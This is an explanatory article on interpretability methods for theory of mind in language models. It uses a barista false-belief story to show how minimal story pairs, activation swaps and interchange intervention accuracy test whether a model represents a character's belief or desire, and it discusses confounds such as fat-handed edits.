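# Story pairs that differ in one character's belief or desire

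## Background: characters' minds and swapped activations

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what people do from what they believe, want or intend. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, and psychologists have since studied the ability mostly in children. More recently, researchers have asked whether language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, internally represent what the characters in a story believe or want. One way to test this is to write two stories that differ only in one character's belief or desire, run the model on both, and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the copied part represents the belief or desire, the model's answer about the character should change to one that the researchers can predict.

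### The false-belief task

The stories are based on a test for children, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted out with puppets in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The experimenter also asks two questions to check that the child remembers where the marble was at first and knows where it is now.

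The right answer is the basket. In that study, 85% of the typically developing four-year-olds gave this answer (Leslie, 2000, *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*). Later work confirmed that children usually start to pass shortly after their fourth birthday.

The test depends on Anne moving the marble while Sally is away. If Sally had stayed and watched, she would look in the box, and a child who never considered her beliefs and simply named the marble's location would also answer "the box". Considering Sally's belief and naming the marble's location lead to different answers only when her belief is false. Leslie adds that the prediction also depends on a desire, as Sally goes to the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there.

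### Noor and the milk

The running example comes from BigToM, a set of model-written test stories introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023). Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The last sentence is either "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk" or "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk".

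In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap and correctly believes the pitcher holds almond milk. In the false-belief version, she doesn't see it and still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. The question that follows ("What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?") is the readout, the question or unfinished sentence whose answer the researchers measure.

Gandhi and colleagues count a model as passing the false-belief version only if it also gets the true-belief version right. A model that had missed the swap would answer "oat milk" both times and get the false-belief version right by accident. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) put belief questions of this kind to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It was right on 95% of the true-belief versions and 33% of the false-belief versions, and it got both versions right for 31% of the stories. Its answers seem to mostly follow the real state of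 the world, which is the opposite failure.

Underneath the story is a small graph, the causal model of the character:

$$\text{percept} \rightarrow \text{belief}, \qquad (\text{belief},\ \text{desire}) \rightarrow \text{action}$$

The percept is what Noor sees or otherwise learns of the swap, and it determines her belief about the pitcher. Her belief and her desire together determine what she does. If she wants oat milk, she carries on when she thinks the pitcher holds it, but has a reason to start again when she thinks it holds almond milk.

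The graph is causal because it also covers what happens when someone sets one of the variables by hand. If Noor's belief is set to "almond milk", regardless of what she saw, her action changes but her percept stays the same. If the order is changed to almond milk instead, the same belief leads to the opposite action.

Asking about the action is harder than asking about the belief, since the answer depends on two steps instead of one. The early-2023 version of GPT-4 that Gandhi and colleagues tested got both versions right for 97% of stories when the question was about belief, and for 79% when it was about action. (These are scores without a worked example in the prompt, and with the character's initial belief left unstated.)

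### Why a right answer is not enough

A model can answer both Noor stories correctly without representing any belief, or even what "Noor" means, by following a simple rule. The model names the first milk mentioned if the last sentence contains "does not see", and the second if it contains "sees".

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish matching people's behaviour from matching the computation that produces it. They use the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Touching its own forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. If an engineer programmed a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot entered its sensory field, the robot would pass. But its success wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that people pass the test in the same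 way.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for this kind of gap in a real model. In their first task, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds fruit that the character may like or dislike, and the character may be wrong about what is inside. Across every combination of beliefs, desires and contents, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning. The researchers then changed the setting to a film festival, where the character chooses between a screening in 5 minutes and one in 90, with film genres in place of fruit. Each case in one task has an exact counterpart in the other, so a single consistent model of minds should produce the same pattern in both, but the correlation between GPT-4o's two sets of predictions was 0.48.

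Some of that gap may have little to do with characters' minds, because GPT-4o may treat the inconvenience of walking across a room differently from that of waiting for a film. The tests also date from November 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Higher scores on both tasks would still not show how a model reached its answers, which requires examining its internal activations.

### What might be inside

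*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) clearly states the hypothesis under test. People with beliefs and goals wrote most of the text that models train on, so representing those beliefs and goals can help a model predict text. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes next.

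A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three types of author. Type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe a different set, and the third type believes both sets. A small neural network trained on the documents, without labels for authorship, learned to encode the author's type. This supports the first claim, since a simple classifier could read the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. To test the second, Andreas started the network from the average internal state of type-A documents, and 89% of what it generated was type-A propositions.

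The evidence from real language models was more limited in 2022, and Andreas describes it as covering narrow aspects of belief and desire. The case studies concern a reviewer's sentiment, the state of objects in a text (such as whether a beaker is empty) and the truthfulness of a supposed author. None of them isolates a story character who holds a false belief.

Zhu and colleagues tested that on the Noor story and others like it. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Mistral-7B-Instruct to detect whether a statement was true from the protagonist's point of view. Classifiers for most components did no better than chance, but those for a group in the middle of the network were more than 80% accurate. Pushing the model's internal state along a direction found this way raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered it on true-belief questions from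 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that the model's internal states contain something relevant to belief that affects its answers. It doesn't show that the model represents Noor's belief in a form that one could move from one story to another.

### Activations and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every token's vector in two steps. Attention draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and the other step processes each vector on its own. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, and the running total of these additions at a given token is its residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token.

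One vector can hold several pieces of information at once, such as who Noor is, which milk came first and what she saw. Each piece may occupy only a few directions within the vector, a low-dimensional subspace, and it is possible to replace that part and leave the rest alone. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

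where $h_{\text{base}}$ is the vector from the run under study, $h_{\text{source}}$ is the vector from the other run, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. Take vectors of only two numbers, (3, 1) for the base and (5, 7) for the source. If the subspace is the second number, the result is (3, 7). In real models the relevant directions usually cut across many of the numbers, so researchers have to search for them.

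Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, train a mask to select directions, rewarding it when the swap produces the answer they predicted. They use 80 story pairs for training and another 80 for validation, because training toward the predicted answer might select directions that work only on the training pairs.

### One swap, step by step

The experiment is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The model answers a question about the base story, here the version in which Noor does not see the swap. The patched-in activations come from the source story, here the version in which she does.

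1. Run the model on the base story and the question. A model that gets it right answers "oat milk".
2. Run it on the source story with the same question. The right answer is now "almond milk". Save the activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run the base story again. At that layer and token, replace the activations (or only a subspace of them) with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the answer.
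5. Make the same swap in the causal model of the character: keep the base story, but give the belief the value it has in the source story. The causal model's answer is "almond milk". Compare the two.

If the altered language model also answers "almond milk", that is one piece of evidence that the chosen activations function as Noor's belief.

The answer "almond milk" is weak evidence on its own that the swap moved a belief, because it is also the source story's answer. Near the end of the computation, the vector at the final token may simply contain the next word, in which case copying it would move that word without moving any belief. Prakash and colleagues face the same problem in an early experiment with CausalToM, their dataset of stories built for such swaps. The base story never mentions Bob, so Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle. After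 they copy in the activations for Bob from a story where he fills the bottle with beer, the answer becomes "beer". They treat this as showing where information flows, and use other story pairs to work out what the information is.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives an arithmetic example of a more telling prediction. The base input is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the source input is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Copying only the "carry" variable from source to base should make the model answer 32. The correct answers to the two problems are 42 and 77, so a model that answers 32 can't have copied either one.

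### Counting the swaps that work

Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of pairs on which the altered language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, each with a base story $b$ and a source story $s$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model and $X$ is the variable being tested, such as Noor's belief. $\mathcal{N}$ is the language model and $\Pi$ is the set of activations thought to carry $X$. The arrow means "replace with the value from the source story", and the bracket equals 1 if the two models' answers agree and 0 otherwise. If 60 of 80 pairs agree, the IIA is 0.75.

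Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the model gets the base or the source input wrong before any swap, so a high IIA applies only to cases the model can already handle. The score also depends on the mix of predictions. If the causal model predicts no change of answer for half the pairs, a swap that has no effect will score 0.5.

Even simple variables usually score below 100%. In two-digit addition, a method that learns the subspace from examples reached an IIA of 65% for the carry at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

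### Why the stories come in pairs

Cruder ways of interfering with a model, such as adding noise to its activations or setting them to zero, may give the later layers values that no text would ever produce. A strange answer might then show only that the model is broken. Activations from a second story are values that the model reaches on some input, and Mueller and colleagues cite this as a main argument for swapping them in.

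The choice of second story also determines what the experiment tests. BigToM has another story in which Mei, a pearl diver, doesn't notice an octopus opening her oyster. Copying activations from Mei's story into Noor's would carry over a different name, place, object and goal along with the belief, and any change in the answer could come from any of them. The right answer to predict would also be unclear, because Mei's belief is about a pearl in an oyster and Noor's is about milk. The two Noor stories are identical up to the last sentence. They form a minimal pair, two texts meant to differ in only one respect, and the causal model gives a definite answer for the swap.

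Even so, the pair doesn't rule out the shortcut based on "sees" and "does not see". A model using that shortcut would still need some internal state to mark "first milk" or "second milk", and swapping that state would change "oat milk" to "almond milk" just as swapping a belief would. Distinguishing the two requires stories in which the shortcut and the belief predict different answers.

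## Choosing what differs and predicting the answer

Writing the character's causal model as equations helps in finding such stories. Before running the language model, one can then work out by hand which answer each hypothesis predicts.

### The Noor story as equations

Noor's belief about the pitcher depends on whether she saw the swap:

$$\text{belief} = \begin{cases} \text{new contents} & \text{if she saw the swap} \\ \text{old contents} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

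What she does depends on whether that belief matches what she wants:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{serve} & \text{if belief} = \text{desire} \\ \text{refill} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the story by Gandhi and colleagues, the old contents are oat milk, the new contents are almond milk, and the desire is oat milk. "Serve" means carrying on with the drink, and "refill" means emptying the pitcher and starting again.

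This is a crude picture of a barista, since a real one might taste the milk, or serve the drink anyway because the queue is long. But it gives exactly one answer for every combination of belief and desire, including combinations that neither story contains. We can predict the effect of copying a variable by fixing it at its source value and recomputing whatever depends on it.

### What the tightest pair cannot separate

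In the tightest pair, the stories differ only in whether Noor sees the swap. In the base story she doesn't see it and serves the drink. In the source story she sees it and refills the pitcher. Suppose that copying activations at some layer and token changes the model's answer from "serve" to "refill". At least three explanations fit:

- The activations carry the percept. The later layers work out that Noor saw the swap, so she believes the pitcher holds almond milk and refills it.
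- The activations carry the belief, and the later layers go straight from "almond milk" to refilling.
- The activations carry the finished answer, the word "refill".

Asking about the belief instead doesn't distinguish the three explanations, because all of them then predict "almond milk". So the pair can show that something that differs between the stories affects the answer through this layer and token. Identifying that variable is harder, because it requires showing that the activations play the causal role of the belief, rather than that of the percept before it or the answer after it.

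Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem with addition. One of their pairs has 17 + 75 as the base input and 11 + 71 as the source input, with the right answers being 92 and 82. The tens digits are the same and both sums end in 2, but only the first requires carrying a one. Copying only the carry from the source should change the base answer to 82, but so should copying the tens digit of the answer, or the whole answer.

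When the pairs differed only in the carry, swaps seemed to locate it in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, at the last token. The researchers concluded that they had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, since it changes whenever the carry does in these pairs. When they used randomly chosen sums as sources, the swaps failed completely. The 65% they report for the carry at this model's best layer averages both kinds of pair, so it doesn't show this failure.

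### A pair with a more telling answer

Exchanging the words "oat" and "almond" throughout the base story gives a better source story. The customer now orders almond milk, Noor fills the pitcher with it, and the coworker replaces it with oat milk, again without Noor seeing. Noor wants almond milk, believes she has it, and serves the drink.

The table gives the expected answer after each variable is copied into the base story. These answers are an illustration worked out from the equations, not experimental results.

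| Copied from the source story | What will Noor do? | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | serve | oat milk |
| Percept | serve | oat milk |
| Belief | **refill** | almond milk |
| Desire | **refill** | oat milk |
| Belief and desire | serve | almond milk |
| Finished answer | serve | almond milk |

Noor serves the drink in both stories, so a model that answers "refill" after the swap can't have copied the source story's answer or kept its own. (In one of the CausalToM experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the predicted drink is likewise the right answer to neither story.)

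An answer of "refill" doesn't show whether the swap changed the belief or the desire, because changing either one creates a mismatch between the pitcher and the order. The belief question distinguishes the two, since its answer changes to "almond milk" only if the belief changed. If researchers swap activations within the story, they can ask both questions after the same swap. Each token draws only on earlier tokens, so the story's activations don't depend on the question that follows. Researchers who study people also vary belief and desire separately.

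The percept row rules out the shortcut based on "sees" and "does not see". Noor misses the swap in both stories, so copying a marker for "does not see", or for "first milk mentioned", does not change the answer. This only works if the belief variable takes values like "oat milk" and "almond milk". If its values were "old contents" and "new contents", it would carry the same information as the percept, since Noor believes the old contents are still there exactly when she missed the swap.

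The last two rows are the same for both questions. Belief and desire together determine the action, so copying both gives the source story's action whichever stories researchers pick. Researchers can distinguish copying both from copying a finished answer only by changing how the two runs express their answers, as in the experiment with "cat" and "dog" below.

### One pair, three hypotheses

If the model doesn't answer "refill", it might still be tracking Noor's belief. It may store a pointer to a word in the story ("the first milk") and look up the milk later. Several kinds of pointer are possible, and in a good pair each kind leads to a different answer.

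Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built pairs like this from simple lists. In their main example, the base text gives four people and what they love: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They then copied the final token's vector from the source run into the base run. The expected answer depends on what that vector contains:

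- If it contains the position of the right pair in the list, which is second, the answer should be "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question, Ann, the answer should be "ale".
- If it contains a direct pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea". In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items each, position largely determined Gemma-2 2B's answers near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Earlier studies had found good evidence for position alone, but they used texts with only two or three groups of items.

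A pointer to "pie" and a copied answer still look the same, because "pie" is also the source text's answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to distinguish them. By their definition, the pointer works only if the word occurs in the base text, whereas a copied answer would be the output either way.

The Noor story has two milks and two actions, so three hypotheses can't each predict a different answer to the same question. Adding a third milk, such as soy, would help. Otherwise, researchers have to combine results from several questions and several story pairs to tell the hypotheses apart.

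### Rules for the expected answer

Researchers should compute the expected answer from the causal model before they run the swap. When there are only two possible actions, someone who chose the explanation afterwards could count almost any change of answer as a success. The causal model can be much richer than Noor's equations. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a purpose-built network, not a language model, that infers where a simulated agent is heading and has separate channels for belief and desire. The researchers edit one channel at a time, for example so that the agent believes its destination is closed and similar places are open. To get an expected answer that doesn't depend on the network, they put the simulator's own agent into the same mental state and let it choose a destination.

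The expected answer should differ from the base story's answer, since otherwise a swap that does nothing counts as a success. Ideally it differs from the source story's answer too. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) met both conditions in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* by changing the answer words. Their prompts contain a few solved examples of a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and then a new case. The source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", which the base prompt replaces with "cat" and "dog" respectively. They selected pairs where, for example, the model answers "true" to the source prompt and "dog" to the base prompt. If the model first works out the answer and then puts it into words, a swap between these two steps should produce "cat".

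In Gemma-7B, swaps before layer 18 usually left the answer as "dog". Swaps at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time for nearly all label sets, and later swaps increasingly gave "true". Tao and colleagues treat 70% as adequate evidence and 90% as very strong. The two prompts also had different new cases, so the model couldn't reach the predicted answer by solving the base prompt's own case.

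The same method would separate the last two rows of the Noor table. Suppose the belief question labels oat milk A and almond milk B in the base run, but C and D in the source run. Copying the belief and desire should then give "B", while copying the finished answer should give "D".

Each variable needs several kinds of pair, because a swap can succeed on one kind for reasons that don't carry over to others. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, found a subspace in Gemma-2 2B that carries the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. They tested it, without retraining, on questions whose options are labeled with digits instead of letters. The answer moved to the source's position on 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source question had digits, but on only 45% to 49% when the base question had them, although the model answers 95% of questions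 with digits correctly without a swap. The model evidently doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the options have digits, which a test using only letters would not have shown.

For some pairs, we should predict no change in the answer. BigToM has suitable stories, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote control versions in which the event doesn't affect the object. In Noor's control story, a musician starts playing while she makes the drink, and whether she notices doesn't affect what she believes about the milk. Suppose the source is the version in which she sees the musician, and the base is the usual story in which she misses the milk swap. She believes the pitcher holds oat milk in both, so copying her belief from the source to the base shouldn't change the answer. If the answer changes to "almond milk", the copied activations may represent only that she saw something, rather than what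 she believes.

A swap that has no effect passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, so it is best to report these pairs separately from those in which the answer should change.

### How MIB fixes its source inputs

Mueller and colleagues built most of these rules into MIB. They argue that the source input largely defines the task. For example, if the source replaces a name with a random one, the model only has to rank the right name above a random name, which is easier than choosing between two people in the story. MIB therefore attaches a fixed set of source inputs to every base input, so all methods use the same pairs.

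| Variable | Source inputs | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | the right option moves, the letters change, or both | the base question's letter at the source's position |
| Letter of the right option | the same | the source question's letter |
| Carry in two-digit addition | half random sums, half sums that change only the carry | the base sum with the source's carry |
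| Country, continent or language of a city | half questions about another attribute, half Wikipedia sentences that mention the city | the source city's value if the base asks about that attribute, otherwise no change |
| Name and position of the giver in a sentence | the two names trade places, the other person gives, or both | a predicted gap between the model's scores for the two names |

In the multiple-choice pairs, one set of source inputs can serve two variables because each variable predicts a different answer. In one base question, the options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, and the right answer is D. In one of its source questions, they are E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white, and the right answer is F. Copying the position from the source question predicts C, the third letter in the base question, while copying the letter predicts F. The best method found the position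 with an IIA of 91% to 100% at the best layer of each of the three models tested.

The city questions have the most careful balance between change and no change. Half of the base questions are about the attribute under test, and the other half are about a different one, so a swap that changes the country should not change the continent. Copying the whole vector changes every attribute at once, and its IIA was only 53% to 62% even at its best layer, compared with 64% to 85% for subspaces learned from examples. The Wikipedia sentences are useful because they contain no question, so there is no finished answer to copy. A story pair could use the same approach by taking the source activations from a story without a question.

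In the last row of the table, the task is to complete a sentence about two people. In one example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership together, and the sentence breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to", so the right completion is "John". The expected result of a swap is a number rather than a word. For GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{gap} = 0.048 + 2.005\,p + 0.768\,t$$

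where $p$ is 1 if the copied position agrees with the base sentence and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ does the same for the copied name. The gap should be about 2.8 without any change, 1.3 if only the name changes, −1.2 if only the position changes, and −2.7 if both do. All four cases give different predictions from a single measurement. Noor's two possible actions can't do this, but the strength of a model's preference for "refill" might, if belief and desire affect it by different amounts.

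Fixed pairs also let us calculate what a swap with no effect would score. Muratore and Mathis copied random subspaces and got an average IIA of 33% for the position of the right option and 26% for the carry. Both numbers follow from the design. A third of the position pairs change only the letters, so the expected answer is the base answer. Half of the carry pairs use random sums, and about half of those leave the carry unchanged, so the expected answer is the base answer in about a quarter of all carry pairs. The learned subspace for the carry reached 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, which is not far above a quarter.

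### What the score leaves open

MIB's rule of dropping pairs that the model gets wrong could exclude most belief stories, since Mistral-7B-Instruct got both versions right for only 31% of those that Zhu and colleagues tested. Muratore and Mathis take the expected answer from the model instead. The researcher lists the possible answers and a rule for transferring them, then takes the value to transfer from the model's own response to the source input. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma-2 2B's own responses and another on the correct answers. When the model had got the source question wrong, swapping the first subspace transferred the model's wrong answer on 86% of pairs, and swapping the second did so on 72%. That makes sense if the activations hold the answer the model worked out, whether or not it is correct. For Noor, the swap would then test which belief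 the model attributes to her, and researchers would have to check separately whether that attribution is correct.

Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA compares only final answers. Two causal models that predict the same answers on every pair therefore get the same score, even if their intermediate steps differ, which is why the choice of pairs matters so much. In their multiple-choice experiments, reshuffling which source went with which base during training lowered the score by between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points, while drawing on a less varied set of sources lowered it by 5.6. Variety is easier to get with multiple-choice questions than with stories, because every question has a right option in some position, but a belief about milk in one story has no counterpart in a story about a pearl diver.

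Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team raised its scores on MIB's variables by using non-linear maps to find them. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because, they argue, a match is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. They add that even a linear subspace with a high IIA may not be the only one that produces the predicted answers, and that it may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

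## Changing a character's belief

Researchers can set the variable for Noor's belief to any value in the equations, but in a story they can only change the words. A change that gives her a different belief usually also changes something else.

### Three edits and their side effects

The simplest edit is to state the belief outright:

- Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk.
- Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk.

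In both versions, the pitcher holds the same milk and Noor has seen the same things. But at most one of the two beliefs can be true, so she may seem competent in one version and confused in the other.

BigToM instead changes what she perceives, so Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The facts are again the same, but she has different evidence in each version. She is right in one and wrong in the other, and a reader might attribute her mistake to carelessness.

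It is also possible to change the event itself:

- As Noor watches, her coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk.
- As Noor watches, her coworker replaces the oat milk with soy milk.

Noor is right in both versions, so she seems equally reliable in each. But the facts now change with her belief, so a model that ignores Noor and just names the milk in the pitcher answers correctly both times. If Noor isn't watching, the same edit changes the facts but not her belief, which gives another control pair like the one with the musician.

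| Edit | Facts | Noor's evidence | Her apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the belief | same | same in the text, though readers may imagine more | differs if only one belief is true |
| Change the percept | same | differs | differs, since she is right in only one version |
| Change an event she sees | differ | differs | same |
| Change an event she misses | differ | same | may differ, if one event makes her belief false |

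If the facts stay fixed and there are only two milks, any change in Noor's belief also changes whether it is true. A third milk avoids this. Suppose Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk in one story and soy milk in the other, and in both a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is away. The customer's order can't specify a kind of milk, or pouring soy would itself look like a mistake. In both stories, the pitcher ends up with almond milk and Noor is wrong about what it contains. The stories differ in her belief and in what the pitcher held earlier.

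### Changing a cause of the belief

The sentence about what Noor sees doesn't mention her belief. In the causal model, the percept comes before the belief, so this edit changes her belief only if the reader infers the belief from what she sees. Mistral-7B-Instruct often failed to make this inference. The scores that Zhu and colleagues report imply that it gave the same answer to both versions for about two-thirds of the stories. A researcher might label such a pair as differing in belief, even though the model's answers show no difference in the belief it attributes to Noor.

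The percept can also affect what Noor does in ways that don't depend on her belief about the milk. If she sees her coworker swap the milk, she may be annoyed or ask what the coworker is doing, and either could interrupt her work on the cappuccino.

Philosophers have worked out what a clean change requires. On the interventionist account of causation, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second while variables off the path between them stay fixed. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, lists the conditions for such an intervention. It must be the only cause of the change in the first variable. It must not change the second variable directly or be correlated with other causes of the second variable that lie off the path.

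In Eronen's example, Jim wants coffee and goes to the kitchen because he believes there is some there. If he believed the coffee was finished, he would probably go to the cafeteria instead, so an intervention on this belief should change where he goes. Telling him that the kitchen is on fire would also keep him out, but it wouldn't show that his belief about coffee matters.

By these conditions, changing "does not see" to "sees" is a reasonable intervention on Noor's percept, but a less clean one on her belief about the milk, because it may also change her mood and her view of the coworker.

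### Beliefs without grounds

Stating a belief outright sets it regardless of what Noor saw, as a "surgical" intervention does to a variable in a causal model. Such interventions are controversial in psychology. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses the philosopher John Campbell's argument that requiring interventions to be surgical causes trouble for psychological states, and that the interventionist account needs amending before it can apply to them.

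Changing a character's belief is difficult partly because people usually have reasons for what they believe. Suppose a story says that Noor watched her coworker pour almond milk into a pitcher, and then says that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk. She may have misread the carton, or her coworker may have lied to her about it. She might check the label in the first case and confront the coworker in the second, so her next action depends on an explanation that the story doesn't give.

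A story can give a character reasons for a stated belief. In BigToM, Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk, and an optional sentence then says that she believes it holds oat milk. Gandhi and colleagues wrote versions with and without this sentence. They expected it to make the question easier and wanted to see whether it would bias the answers. Noor's belief is well supported only because she has just poured the milk. If an editor changes the stated belief to almond milk, it conflicts with what she did. Adding that someone told her it was almond milk would explain the belief, but it would again change her percept, since it changes what she has learned.

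A bare sentence such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" avoids the conflict because the story contains no evidence either way, so the reader has to accept the statement.

### Fat-handed interventions

Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that changing only one mental state at a time is a general problem in psychology. Researchers cannot manipulate a thought or feeling directly, so they have to use instructions, tasks or other outside stimuli, which typically change several psychological variables at once. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". For example, nobody currently knows how to make someone feel a loss of control without also affecting other states such as motivation, attention or anxiety.

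The main example is the theory that self-control is a resource that people can use up. In some experiments, participants resist eating cookies and then attempt a second task that requires self-control. If they do badly, they may have used up their self-control, or resisting the cookies may have made them frustrated or less motivated. Psychologists can't easily tell which, because they can measure these states only indirectly, through self-reports and behavior.

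Eronen is more optimistic about misinformation experiments. Participants watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, and researchers later tell them the hat was red. When asked, the participants report a red hat. Eronen treats this as an intervention on a specific belief, and thinks random assignment and standard controls can make other explanations unlikely. The two views are compatible because a belief about a hat is much narrower than self-control, so changing it disturbs fewer other mental states.

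The model that reads about Noor is in a similar position to the participants, though Noor herself has no hidden psychology to disturb. Researchers shape the model's representation of her through words, and those words may change several parts of it. Swapping activations changes the representation more directly, but it can copy anything that differs between the two stories. If one sentence changes Noor's belief, her mood and her opinion of the coworker, copying a whole vector may transfer all three. Training a subspace on such pairs doesn't solve this, because the training doesn't separate differences that always occur together.

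### What readers infer from one detail

Political scientists have measured a version of this problem. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers wanted to learn how this one difference affects support for a military attack.

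The comparison works only if the two descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background:

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the version that person $i$ reads, and $B_i$ is what that person then believes about the background. Dafoe and colleagues tested this with placebo questions, which ask about things the edit shouldn't affect. They asked about ten features of the country ten years earlier, including its region, religion, wealth and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the answers differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States, which is a sensible inference from what real democracies tend to be like.

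Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a specific country, didn't help.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on features such as religion or region.
- Letting an accident decide worked best. In this version, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either dies, and the military takes over, or survives, and the country remains a democracy.

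Readers can infer other facts about a story from an event even when chance decided it. In a study of subsidized childcare, a lottery decided whether an employee got a place, but people who read that they had won still imagined a somewhat different company from people who read that they had lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the losers may have inferred that there were few places. But differences in readers' background beliefs don't always overturn a result. In the nuclear weapons study, every version led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

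These readers were human, but a language model learns from text in which the same features tend to go together, so "Noor does not see" might suggest an inattentive barista in the way that "democracy" suggests a rich country. An accident could help here too, by making it a matter of luck whether Noor sees the swap. In both stories the phone rings and she turns away to answer it, but in one it rings just before the swap and in the other just after. Researchers could also ask the model placebo questions, such as whether Noor is good at her job or which milk the customer ordered, and check that the answers match across the two stories.

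Dafoe and colleagues warn that a scenario becomes less plausible as the researcher specifies more of its details, so specifying all of them is not a good alternative.

### Stated and inferred beliefs in the same model

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares asserted beliefs, which the text states outright, with derived beliefs, which the reader must infer from what the character could perceive.

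Their texts are very short, and the answer is always a color. In an asserted item, the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, and the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is". In a derived item, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is "blue". The experiments used open Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, because the 3-billion-parameter models they tried were unreliable on the derived items.

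The first comparison changed only the text, using 200 items per model. Switching which painter the character sees changed the derived belief to the other color in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When a clause about what the character sees was added to an asserted item, the answer stayed the same in every case for both Qwen models and in 95% of cases for Mistral.

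Later evidence can still override a stated belief. In a separate test on 80 items, GPT-4o-mini read that a character believed an object was a certain color and that someone then painted it a different color. If the character saw this happen, the model gave the new color 91% of the time. If not, it gave the stated color 84% of the time. When the belief was restated after the object was painted, the model gave the stated color every time. The model seems to treat the statement as describing the character's belief at that point in the story, so a belief meant to hold at the end is best stated after the last relevant event.

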